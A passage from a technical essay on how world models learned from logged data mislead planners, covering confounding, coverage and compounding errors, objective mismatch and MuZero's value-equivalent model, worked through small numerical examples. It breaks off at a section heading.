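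Comparing demonstrators can help in the same way as comparing two controllers. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. One such video isn't enough to identify the hidden actions or the dynamics. If the recordings come from several known demonstrators who face the same dynamics but behave differently enough, both can be identified, except for the actions' labels. A small amount of labelled data then supplies those labels.

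### A cause that the log leaves out

So far the log has contained everything that the old policy responded to. Suppose instead that a helmsman is holding a boat on course in a crosswind. The boat's sideways drift is

y = u + 2w

where u is the rudder correction and w is the wind, which the helmsman feels and nobody records. He steers against it, imperfectly, with u = −w + v. The error v is unrelated to the wind and has the same variance, which can be set to 1. Regressing drift on rudder gives the slope

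Cov(u, y) / Var(u) = 1 + 2 × Cov(u, w) / Var(u) = 1 + 2 × (−1/2) = 0

In the model, the rudder appears to have no effect, because when the helmsman turned it hard, the wind was usually pushing hard the other way, and on average the two cancel exactly. A planner that uses this model leaves the rudder alone, so the drift changes from w + v to 2w and its variance doubles from 2 to 4.

This is omitted-variable bias, the textbook form of endogeneity. The estimated effect is the true effect (here 1) plus the effect of the omitted cause (2) times the slope from regressing that cause on the action (−1/2). This bias is harder to detect than the robot's problem. The robot's log leaves b completely undetermined, and an engineer who computes a standard error will notice. The boat's log has plenty of variation in u, so the regression gives a unique estimate, and a longer log only narrows the error bars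 around the wrong value, zero.

Randomness in the old policy shrinks the bias but doesn't remove it. If the variance of v is k times that of w, the slope is 1 − 2/(1 + k). A helmsman with no random error (k = 0) produces a slope of −1, which has the wrong sign. The slope rises to 0.5 with k = 3 and 0.8 with k = 9, but by then the steering is mostly noise.

Løvland, Imsland and Grimstad (2025), in *On a closed-loop identification challenge in feedback optimization*, work out what unlimited data would give in a setting closer to industrial practice. A controller with gain K tries to keep an output y at a target r, using u = K(r − y). The output is y = Gu + w, where G is the true effect of the input and w is an unrecorded disturbance. Both r and w vary, independently of each other. For a single input and output, the least-squares estimate of G converges to

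ΛG + (1 − Λ)(−1/K), with Λ = Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(w))

If movements of the target dominate, Λ is near 1 and the estimate is nearly right. If disturbances dominate, the estimate approaches −1/K, which depends only on the old controller and not on the machine. With G = 1 and K = 2, the estimate is 0.25, a quarter of the true effect, when the target and the disturbance have equal variance, and −0.2 when the disturbance has four times the variance of the target.

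The sign of such an estimate determines whether a planner moves toward the optimum or away from it. Løvland and colleagues consider an optimiser that adjusts the input step by step, measures the real output each time, and uses the model only to decide which direction to move. This method can tolerate errors in the size of the estimate. With an estimate of 0.25, the optimiser takes steps that are too small but still reaches the optimum. With −0.2, it moves away from the optimum at every step, despite measuring the real output. In the one-dimensional case, convergence requires Λ > 1/(1 + GK), which is exactly the condition for the estimate to have the right sign. They also simulated a system with two inputs and two outputs, using models fitted to 5,000 closed-loop observations. The optimiser converged for small disturbances and diverged for large enough ones.

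### Observing an action and choosing one

An action in a log can be evidence about the circumstances in which someone took it. In an example from *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), seeing that a lawn sprinkler has been running for ten minutes gives information about the season, and so about rain, but turning it on for ten minutes does not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for the second case is do(a), which means that the action is set from outside and no longer depends on whatever normally determines it.

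*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this can matter, using a problem small enough to solve by hand. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows which box has the prize opens one of them. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

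Every record ends with a prize, so a model fitted to the records predicts a prize with probability 1 whether the input is box 1 or box 2. These predictions are perfectly accurate for the expert. If an agent that doesn't know where the prize is uses the model to choose, the model still predicts a certain prize for either box, but the agent's real chance is one half.

Let θ be the box that holds the prize and a the box opened. Conditioning on a = 1 uses Bayes' rule:

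P(θ=1 | a=1) = P(a=1 | θ=1) × P(θ=1) / P(a=1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1

The term P(a=1 | θ=1) describes how the expert chooses. It belongs in the calculation when the expert opened the box, because the location of the prize caused the choice. When the agent picks without knowing θ, there is no such link and the term has to go:

P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = P(θ=1) = ½

P(prize | do(a=1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The difference persists after the agent opens the box. Suppose it opens box 1 and finds the frog. If the agent treats its action as an intervention, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2. If it treats the action as evidence, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, because the choice of box 1 already ruled out θ = 2 and the frog rules out θ = 1. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

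They call the error a self-delusion and, in a footnote, distinguish it from the confounding of observational data. Their agent may have a correct joint model of the expert and the boxes and go wrong only in how it updates. In a world model fitted without θ, the error comes directly from the data, because the expert in the records always finds the prize and the fitted probability is therefore 1. Making the action an input doesn't help, because the model still learns the expert's success rate. If the expert found the prize nine times in ten, the fitted probability would be 0.9, while the agent's real chance would be one half.

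The same thing can happen even when the log is complete, if the designer leaves part of it out of the model. Predicting whole images takes a lot of computation, so many planners use a partial model, which skips the intermediate observations and predicts the reward from a sequence of actions. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The true expected reward of the sequence "visit, hug" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

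If the old policy hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, nearly every hug in the log involved a teddy, so the partial model predicts a reward close to 1 for hugging. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, it should, because the most it could get in the forest is 0.5, by hugging only teddies. The planner sends it into the forest anyway, because the predicted reward for hugging is higher than 0.6.

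The prediction becomes more over-optimistic as the old policy improves. If the old policy does the right thing with probability p, whichever bear it meets, the predicted reward for "visit, hug" is p − 0.5(1 − p). A coin-flipping policy (p = 0.5) gives 0.25, which is correct, but with p = 0.9 the prediction rises to 0.85. Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for this problem and calculated the model that unlimited data from each would produce. The partial model again became unrealistically optimistic as the old policy improved, which challenges the assumption that expert data are the best data. In a simplified Pac-Man game, where the model was learned rather than calculated exactly, planning with the partial model also earned visibly less reward. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, plans with such a partial model, though Rezende and colleagues say that its other features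 reduce the problem.

### Information that the old policy made redundant

In the forest example, a designer chose what the model would leave out. A network that learns its own compressed state can also leave out an important variable if the policy that produced the data makes that variable look unnecessary during training. *Bad Habits* (Miguel Suau and co-authors, 2023) named this policy confounding.

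In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) explains the problem using a corridor of seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent observes its position and whether it has the key. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without. In training it always starts at position 2, and the best policy is to go left for the key and then right to the door. An agent following that policy always has the key when it reaches position 3 or beyond. Position alone therefore predicts the reward perfectly in that part of the corridor, so a network doesn't need to track the key. If the same agent starts at position 6 without the key, it heads straight for the door.

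The formal definition compares two quantities. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the representation keeps, and π the policy. The representation is confounded by π if, for some state and action,

R(Φ(s), a) under π ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a) under π

or if the same inequality holds for the probability of the next Φ. The left side covers only the states that π visits. The right side covers every state with the same value of Φ, visited or not. At position 6 the left side is 1, because the trained agent always arrives with the key. The right side is 1 or 0, depending on the key. A representation that passes this test for all states and actions is Markov in the sense used earlier: it keeps everything that determines the next reward and the next state.

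In Suau's experiments in three simple environments, agents trained on raw action values failed when forced off their usual paths, while agents trained on the advantage, which is the action's value minus the average value of the situation, did not. These experiments trained policies and value functions rather than world models, but the definition covers transitions as well as rewards, so a world model with a compressed latent state can lose the key in the same way. Its training loss would not show this while the logs come from the trained agent.

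### Changing one action and checking the response

Ordinary prediction error misses all of this, because it compares predictions with outcomes of the actions that the old policy chose. A more direct test changes an action and compares the predicted change in outcome with the real one. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a score of this kind. They run a simulator twice from the same state, once with the original actions and once with a small change to the first action, and call the difference between the two results Δ. The world model's predicted difference is Δ̂. The action-perturbation score is

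AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

averaged over many starting states, with more weight on those where the true response is large. A score of 0 is perfect. A score of 1 is what a model gets by ignoring the change, and anything above 1 is worse than ignoring it. Subtracting one prediction from another also cancels any constant error in the predicted state.

For the balancing robot, the one-step score is the distance between the fitted b and the true value of 1. The (0.5, 0) model scores 1 and the minimum-norm model scores about 1.23. Both have the lowest possible prediction error on the old controller's data.

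Gaggar and colleagues applied the test to TD-MPC2 on two simulated robot-arm tasks, pushing a cube to a target and inserting a peg into a box. They froze everything except the part of the network that predicts the next latent state, and retrained that part on three datasets of 100,000 interactions each. The first swept the workspace on a uniform grid. The second recorded an expert policy, and the third recorded the expert with random noise added to its actions. These are the results for predictions five steps ahead:

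| Task | Training data | Error in predicted state | Action-perturbation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push | Expert | 0.039 | 0.72 |
| Push | Expert with noise | 0.033 | 0.62 |
| Push | Uniform grid | 0.135 | 2.28 |
| Peg | Expert | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Peg | Expert with noise | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Peg | Uniform grid | 0.218 | 1.53 |

The expert and noisy-expert models have similar state errors, but Gaggar and colleagues report that the noisy data have an advantage in action sensitivity of about 16% for pushing and 48% for the peg task. The expert-only model of the peg task scores above 1, which means it predicts the effect of a changed action worse than a model that ignores the change. Models trained on the grid data do badly on both measures, probably because 100,000 interactions spread over the whole workspace leave too few near any one place. Varying the actions seems to help most around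 the states that the task involves.

On the pushing task, the model trained on noisy data does better than the expert-only model at three to five steps but worse at one, two and ten. At one step it scores 1.31 against 0.76, and Gaggar and colleagues suspect that it exaggerates the effect of small changes. The scores also include some error from the linear map that converts latent states into positions. That error alone accounts for a score of 0.37 on the pushing task at five steps.

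This is a small workshop study, with two tasks, one base model and no physical robot. The test must restart the world from exactly the same state, which only a simulator allows. Gaggar and colleagues leave open how closely the score tracks the quality of the resulting plans. Their comparison does show that two models with similar prediction errors can differ a good deal in how well they predict the effect of an action.

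### When the problem goes away

With enough data and a flexible enough model, ordinary fitting learns the correct effects of actions if two conditions hold. First, the model's inputs must include everything that influenced both the old policy's action and the outcome. Second, given those inputs, the old policy must have had some chance of taking each action the planner might consider. The outcome that follows an action in the log then has the same distribution, given the inputs, as the outcome of choosing that action.

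The balancing robot meets only the first condition, and the boat meets only the second. The forest example shows that "fully observed" has to mean observed by the model, because the agent saw the bear and the log recorded it, but the model didn't receive it. Deliberately random actions would fix all three cases. Economists can sometimes use an instrument instead, which is an outside influence that changes the action and affects the outcome only through it.

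Researchers often assume the conditions without arguing for them. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), which studies planning with video models, explicitly assumes standard identifiability conditions, so that the fitted distribution of videos given an action equals the distribution that would result from taking it. This assumption is easy to defend for data from a simulator with a known, randomised policy. It is harder to defend for recordings of people, who respond to things outside the frame and act on their memories and intentions.

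The first condition is less demanding than it looks, because the model doesn't need every cause. It needs enough to account for how the old policy chose. Rezende and colleagues use the fact that, when the old policy is a computer program, its designers can record any step of its calculation. They save the action that the program intended, z, before it adds random exploration, and they give z to the model along with the action a that it took. The effect of choosing a is then

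P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(z) × P(y | z, a), summed over the values of z

which requires every action to have some chance of occurring after every intention. In the boat example, z is −w, the correction that the helmsman meant to make. Since y = u + 2w = u − 2z, regressing the drift on both u and z gives the rudder its true effect of 1, and nobody has to measure the wind. Rezende and colleagues call a model causally correct with respect to a set of interventions if it stays accurate after each of them, which has the same relative form as Hurwicz's definition of structure. They claim correctness only for changes of policy, and not for other changes to the environment.

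A model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions still can't answer every "what if" question. After a bad crossing, the boat's owner may ask where it would have ended up with a different rudder angle in the same wind. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained on what actually happened can't answer this on its own, whatever its data or capacity, because no record shows the outcomes of two actions under the same disturbance. When the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, the paper's workaround is to add the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions to the observed outcome. For the boat, this is exact if the model has the rudder's effect right. With the confounded estimate of zero, it would give the same outcome for every rudder angle.

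Expert data tend to break the second condition. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the agent can see where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, so the delusion disappears. They can conclude this because they specified the contents of each box for every combination of prize and choice. A model learned from the expert's records would have to extrapolate to half of those combinations, since an expert who knows where the prize is never opens the box with the frog.

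## When planning reaches states the data did not cover

A model fitted to the prize-finding expert's records has no data on what happens when someone opens the wrong box, so it must extrapolate. Gaps like this can ruin a plan even when the log records every relevant variable and the environment never changes. How much they matter depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does and how often the new policy encounters one.

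### From a one-step error to a value error

The simulation lemma is the standard bound on how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the real environment. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024) give both the classic proof and a tighter bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model predicts the rewards correctly. The value of a state is then at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is the effective horizon H. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state. In the shop, if a single unit on the shelf sells out with probability 0.9 and the model gives 0.8, the model has misplaced 0.1 of the probability in that row.

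Now fix a policy. Write P(s′|s) for the real chance of moving from s to s′ under that policy, and V(s) for the policy's real value. P̂ and V̂ are the same quantities in the model. Each value is the current reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′) then splits the gap into two sums:

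V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The sum containing P − P̂ is the cost of getting this one step wrong. At worst, the model moves a share δ of the probability between a state worth H and a state worth nothing, which costs γδH. The sum containing V − V̂ is an average of the gaps at the next states, so it is at most γD, where D is the largest gap at any state. These limits hold at every state, including the one where the gap equals D:

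D ≤ γδH + γD

D ≤ γδH / (1−γ) = γδH²

The horizon appears squared because the model can make a mistake at each of roughly H steps, and a single mistake can lose all the remaining reward, which is worth up to H. Errors in the predicted rewards are less serious, adding only εH if each prediction is off by at most ε.

These are the bounds for a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step:

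| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value, H | Classic bound | Tight bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

The last row uses Dreamer 4's discount factor. The classic bound in that row is more than three times the largest possible value, so every possible value satisfies it.

Lobel and Parr explain why the classic bound is so loose. Its proof lets the model misplace a fresh δ of probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They instead track the overlap between the real and the predicted distribution over states. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − δ of the overlap, so at least (1−δ)ᵗ is left after t steps, and only the remainder can earn a different reward:

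error ≤ Σ γᵗ [1 − (1−δ)ᵗ] = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) = γδH² / (1 + γδH)

When δ is much smaller than 1/H, the denominator is close to 1 and the classic bound is nearly right. No smaller bound is possible, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this one. Their case amounts to a machine that yields a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a model that wrongly includes a probability δ of permanent breakdown at each step. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the machine's true value is 100, but its value under the model is about 50. If the machine instead has a real 1% risk of breakdown at each step and the model omits it, the value under the model is about twice the true value.

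Using the model to choose a policy can double the loss, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy by up to the bound and overestimate the value of the policy the planner prefers by the same amount. A planner can reduce the bound by looking fewer steps ahead, but it then ignores anything that happens after those steps.

### Errors that the average hides

The δ in the lemma is the worst error over all states and actions. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a bound on this error is hard to achieve or check in practice. The training loss, by contrast, is an average over the old policy's states and actions.

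Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of the lemma that also uses an average. Let d_new(s,a) be the share of its time that the new policy spends on each state-action pair in the real environment, counting later steps for less. Let δ(s,a) be the probability that the model misplaces there. Then

error ≤ γH² × Σ d_new(s,a) δ(s,a)

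Training makes a similar sum small, but with d_old, the old policy's share of time, in place of d_new. Multiplying and dividing by d_old connects them:

Σ d_new δ = Σ d_old × (d_new / d_old) × δ ≤ C × Σ d_old δ

The fraction d_new/d_old is called the density ratio, and C is its largest value.

Suppose a warehouse robot's old policy spent 0.1% of its time on a ramp. The model is perfect everywhere else, but on the ramp it assigns half the probability to the wrong next states. Its average error on the old data is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. The ramp is a shortcut, so a planner produces a new policy that spends half its time there. The average error is now 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The density ratio on the ramp is 500, so the average error grows by the same factor. With H = 10, the bound on the value error rises from 0.045 to 22.5, which is more than twice the largest possible value. A held-out test set of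 1,000 transitions from the old policy would contain only about one from the ramp.

A coverage condition is an assumption that C is finite or below some stated number. The cautious shopkeeper's log fails any such condition for the better policy, because the density ratio is infinite for orders the shopkeeper never placed.

Evaluating a single policy requires data on only the states and actions that policy reaches. Planning requires broader coverage, because the planner uses the model to choose where to go. The data must cover every policy it might choose, unless something limits that choice, such as a penalty for leaving the data.

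Luo and colleagues give another bound that replaces the density ratio with a direct comparison of the two policies. It uses the model's average error on the old data, ε_m, and the largest difference between the policies' action probabilities in any state, ε_π. Both are KL divergences, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With rewards of at most 1,

error ≤ √2 γH² √ε_m + 2√2 H² √ε_π

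More data from the old policy can reduce ε_m but not ε_π. With H = 10, the term in ε_π alone reaches the largest possible value, 10, at ε_π = 0.00125. That is roughly the difference between an old policy that picks each of two actions half the time and a new policy that picks one of them 52.5% of the time. Real errors are usually much smaller than this worst case, but a low average error on the old data still guarantees very little about a policy that behaves even slightly differently.

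### How errors compound in a rollout

Errors made early in a rollout carry forward. Suppose every step adds a new error of at most ε, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by K. Then

error after n steps ≤ ε (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

K depends on the policy. Suppose a model of the balancing robot has the motor's effect right but predicts every lean 0.01 too high. In a rollout of the old controller, which halves the lean at each step, K is 0.5 and the total error never exceeds 0.02. In a rollout with the motor off, K is 1.2 and the error reaches 1.87 after twenty steps. Even very long test rollouts would not reveal this growth if they all used the old controller.

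This calculation is optimistic because it keeps ε fixed. Once a predicted state has drifted away from the training data, the next prediction is likely to be worse. Luo and colleagues say that some methods keep rollouts under about ten steps because of the quadratic growth in the lemma. They also describe multi-step models, which take the current state and a sequence of actions and predict the later states directly. Such a model never uses its own predictions as input, but it has to learn a more complicated function, which can make its errors larger.

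Compounding errors have given model-based reinforcement learning a bad reputation, which Jiang finds hard to reconcile with the theory. He measures error as a fraction of the largest possible return, which already contains one factor of the horizon H, so by this measure the error grows only linearly with H. The error grows at least linearly for almost every method that learns from single transitions, and often quadratically for popular model-free methods when the task is to choose a policy.

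Jiang suggests that this happens because practitioners minimise the wrong one-step error. The theory assumes a model that outputs probabilities and is trained to give high probability to what happened. With enough data and a suitable class of models, this training makes δ small on average. Many neural world models instead output a single next state and are trained to minimise its distance from the real one, which need not make δ small.

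In the shop example, the prediction with the lowest squared error for a full shelf is 0.9 of a unit left. That stock level never occurs, so δ = 1, and on the next step of the rollout the model has to predict what happens to a shelf with 0.9 of a unit on it. Jiang cites 2017 work by Erik Talvitie, which found that models of raw pixels easily generate images the real system could never produce, and that errors often accumulate badly afterwards.

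Minimising distance is justified if states that are close together have similar values in the model. If the values of two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them, a prediction that misses by 0.01 changes the value by at most 0.01L. Many linear control problems are smooth in this way, but controlling a robot at the top of a staircase is not, since moving it a centimetre can make it fall.

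### What prediction error leaves out

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem, which is that training maximises the likelihood of the next state while the planner maximises reward, and improving one may not improve the other. They compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Models with higher likelihood on expert data tended to earn more reward, though with a lot of scatter, but the researchers found no clear trend when they measured likelihood on data representing the whole state space.

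They also took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that a model can have a high likelihood and still earn a low reward, but ordinary training may rarely produce one like this. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, observe that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. By 2023 there was enough research on remedies for Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) to propose a taxonomy in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

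The mismatch persists in newer models. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, present an open-source platform for testing world models and try it on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They tested LeWorldModel and PLDM, another model that predicts compressed states, after training both on expert data. There were four levels of distribution shift, with 256 trajectories at each:

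1. expert trajectories from the training set;
2. expert trajectories held out from training;
3. trajectories from a random policy;
4. trajectories from a random policy, with changes to colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds as well.

Prediction error was higher under stronger shift, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even at the strongest shift, so the error poorly predicted which plans would work. Maes and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs contribute more to the failures than the size of the error. The two are hard to separate because unfamiliar inputs also raise the error.

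In a further test, Maes and colleagues changed one visual feature at a time. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 50.8% to 12% when they recoloured the agent and to 6% when they recoloured the canvas. These failures of coverage come from a new appearance rather than a new policy. Their result for TD-MPC2 is closer to the problem of a changed policy. When they trained that agent only on the fixed expert dataset, it succeeded on 12% of Push-T trials, compared with 94% for LeWorldModel. They suspect that it generates actions outside the data and that the predictor gets the outcomes of those actions wrong.

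Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, examined coverage more directly by continuing to train LeWorldModel on Push-T and testing its plans after every pass through the data. The first extra pass cut one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94.4%. Four more passes cut the error by another 11%, but success barely changed. Across the fifteen checkpoints, three from each pass, the correlation between error and success was −0.01.

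Cheung and He then sorted the tests by how often the block's starting position appeared in the training data. The original model succeeded 80% of the time from rare positions and 100% of the time from common ones. Poor coverage would produce this gap, but the rare positions are mostly near the edge of the workspace, where the task may simply be harder. They also resampled the training data to raise the share of rare positions from 27.1% to 43.6%. Success from those positions rose by 1.2 percentage points, with an interval from −3.6 to 6.0, so there was no detectable gain. Resampling only repeats existing recordings, and new recordings of the rare positions might have helped more.

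Prediction error can also mislead because it counts every part of the state equally. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal while irrelevant objects move around. They added noise to the model's predictions of either the relevant parts of the state or the irrelevant objects. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded 97% and 37% of the time. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant parts of the state.

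Relevance depends on the task. In a second task, a colour that was only decorative in the first determined which of two goals was safe, and the ranking of the models reversed. Wang and colleagues knew which parts mattered because they had designed the grid. When they tried to estimate relevance from a learned model, as a practitioner would have to, they got a negative result.

Some planning failures have little to do with the model's predictions. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three LeWorldModel checkpoints in an environment with two rooms joined by a door. For goals 25 steps away, planning worked better with more accurate checkpoints. For goals 100 steps away, planning with the least accurate checkpoint reached 80% of the goals, compared with 14% and 26% for the other two.

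In a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) traces this to the planner's score, which is the squared distance between the compressed states of the predicted endpoint and the goal. Beyond a certain range, that distance stops rising with real distance and then falls, so a planner can improve its score by moving away from the goal. Singh replaced the score with a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal, and the most accurate checkpoint's success rate rose from 26% to 98% with no change to the model. The evidence comes from one simple environment and one training run per checkpoint, but it is a good reason to check the planner before blaming the model. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) checks the planner by replacing the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly. It finds that planning gets useful guidance only for targets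 near the point where the imagined rollout stops.

### Data from broader policies

If the density ratio matters, data from a policy that does more varied things should produce a better model. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, tested this as part of a study of robots trained to imitate demonstrations. They measure a policy's breadth by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts from the same starting point succeeds. If q is the chance of success on a single attempt, this is

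pass@k = 1 − (1−q)ᵏ, averaged over starting points

A policy that succeeds half the time from every starting point has the same pass@1, 50%, as one that always succeeds from half of the starting points and never from the rest. The first policy's pass@5 is 97%, while the second's is still 50%.

Sun and colleagues found that long training tends to make policies narrow. Single-attempt success can keep rising after pass@k for large k starts to fall, because the policy becomes more reliable where it already works but loses its occasional successes elsewhere.

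On a real robot doing a version of Push-T, they recorded 200 attempts with an early checkpoint of a policy and 200 with the final one, keeping the failures. They trained one world model on the demonstrations plus the early checkpoint's attempts, and another on the demonstrations plus the final checkpoint's attempts. They tested both models on 100 attempts by checkpoints from in between. The model trained on the early checkpoint's attempts predicted the next four video frames with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27.9 decibels, against 26.8 for the other model. For the four frames after that, the ratios were 25.2 and 24.1. Both differences are 1.1 decibels, which corresponds to roughly a fifth less squared error.

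The experiment is small and measures the quality of predicted images, not the quality of plans. The early checkpoint was also the better policy on this robot, by 10 percentage points on single attempts, so something besides breadth may also have helped.

Variety in the training data helps only in the states the new policy will visit. *PlayWorld* (2026) trains a robot world model on autonomous play, in which the robot handles objects without human control. The model's predicted success rates for a range of other policies correlated at 0.88 with the real ones. A model trained on human play did worst and often produced blurry predictions, possibly because people's behaviour varied in ways that didn't match the policies' behaviour. The evenly spread grid data in Gaggar and colleagues' experiments had a similar weakness, even though such data keep the density ratio from becoming infinite.

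### A model that only gets values right

Much prediction error is harmless, so perhaps a model shouldn't be trained to predict everything. In the proof of the simulation lemma, a wrong prediction does damage only through the sum Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′). If the model confuses two states with the same value, the sum is zero and the error is harmless. Value-aware methods therefore train the model by penalising errors in the value of the next state instead of errors in the state itself.

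Christopher Grimm and colleagues turned the idea into a definition in 2020. Take a set of policies Π and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. A model is value equivalent with respect to these sets if, for every π in Π, every v and every state s,

r̂(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) v(s′) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) v(s′)

where the rewards and probabilities are those under π. The model may get the next state as wrong as it likes, provided that this calculation comes out right.

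MuZero is the best-known system of this type. Its model compresses the current situation into a latent state, then predicts the reward, the value and the action probabilities that its own search would produce for each imagined step. Its training loss does not compare the predicted latent state with the real next observation. MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi.

The drawback is that values depend on the policy, so a model that predicts the old policy's value correctly can be wrong about a new policy's value. Suppose a door leads to a workshop, but a robot's model predicts a storeroom. The old policy walks straight through either room and collects a reward of 5 on the far side, so the model predicts its value correctly. A new policy that stopped to use the tools in the workshop would collect 10, but the model predicts 5 for it, so planning with the model does not show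 that the new policy is better.

Jiang shows that a wrong model can also get a lower loss than the true one when training uses only rewards. His example is equivalent to a game in which a light comes on red or green with equal probability and the player wins 1 by pressing the matching button. The data come from a player who presses at random. To compute the loss, the software replays the recorded button press in the model and compares the predicted reward with the recorded one.

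The true model samples its own random light, independent of the light in the record. Its predicted reward is therefore wrong half the time, and its average squared error is 1/2. A false model in which the light is always amber and either button gives a reward of 0.5 has an average squared error of 1/4. Training therefore selects the amber model, even with unlimited data. That model predicts a reward of 0.5 for matching the light, but this strategy actually gets a reward of 1 every time.

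This problem comes from randomness in the environment, but planning can also fail in a deterministic environment. In another of Jiang's examples, a false model predicts a reward of 100 for choosing "right" at all H steps, when the true reward is 0, and is correct about every other sequence. Random data contain the all-"right" sequence with probability 1/2ᴴ, or about one in a million for twenty steps. The density ratio for individual states and actions is never more than 2, so coverage is excellent by the usual standard. Ordinary next-state prediction would quickly expose the false model, because the model predicts states that never occur. A loss based only on rewards does not use that evidence, so it needs data that cover whole sequences of actions.

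### Testing MuZero on policies it never ran

*What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) tests how well MuZero's model evaluates different policies. It covers 30 agents trained on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic and fully observed, with no hidden causes or reacting agents, so this is a fairly clean test of the effect of data coverage.

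The model predicted rewards almost perfectly over a few steps when actions came from the policy that collected its data, though its errors grew with the number of steps. He et al. then ranked all possible short action sequences by how likely that policy was to take them. The model's errors were larger for less likely sequences. This pattern held in all three environments and seemed to get stronger with training, perhaps because the policy became less random.

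They also saved each agent at several points in its training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, which are the better policies that planning is supposed to find. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the evaluation covered only five steps.

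In their last set of experiments, He and colleagues tested planning with MuZero's learned model. MuZero's search normally concentrates on actions to which its policy network assigns high probability. When they removed this guidance and let the search try all actions equally, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but far less well than the same search with the real simulator. With the guidance restored, planning improved on the policy network by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. These tests replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts to isolate the model, so the scores are not those of the full system.

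He and colleagues conclude that the policy network speeds up the search and also keeps it among actions for which the model is accurate. MuZero also changes its policy gradually and gathers new data as it goes. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on values can support a very different policy.

Value equivalence is relative to a set of policies, just as structure in Hurwicz's definition is relative to a set of interventions. MuZero's training data come from the policies it has already run, and its model was not fully accurate even for the current policy. To guarantee optimal planning, the model would need the right values for every deterministic policy, and a problem with only twenty states and two actions has about a million of those. Unlike in Lucas's economy, the true dynamics stay the same throughout training. In Cart Pole, the later models are better at evaluating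 the later policies because MuZero has by then collected data with them.

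## Why an optimiser finds the model's errors

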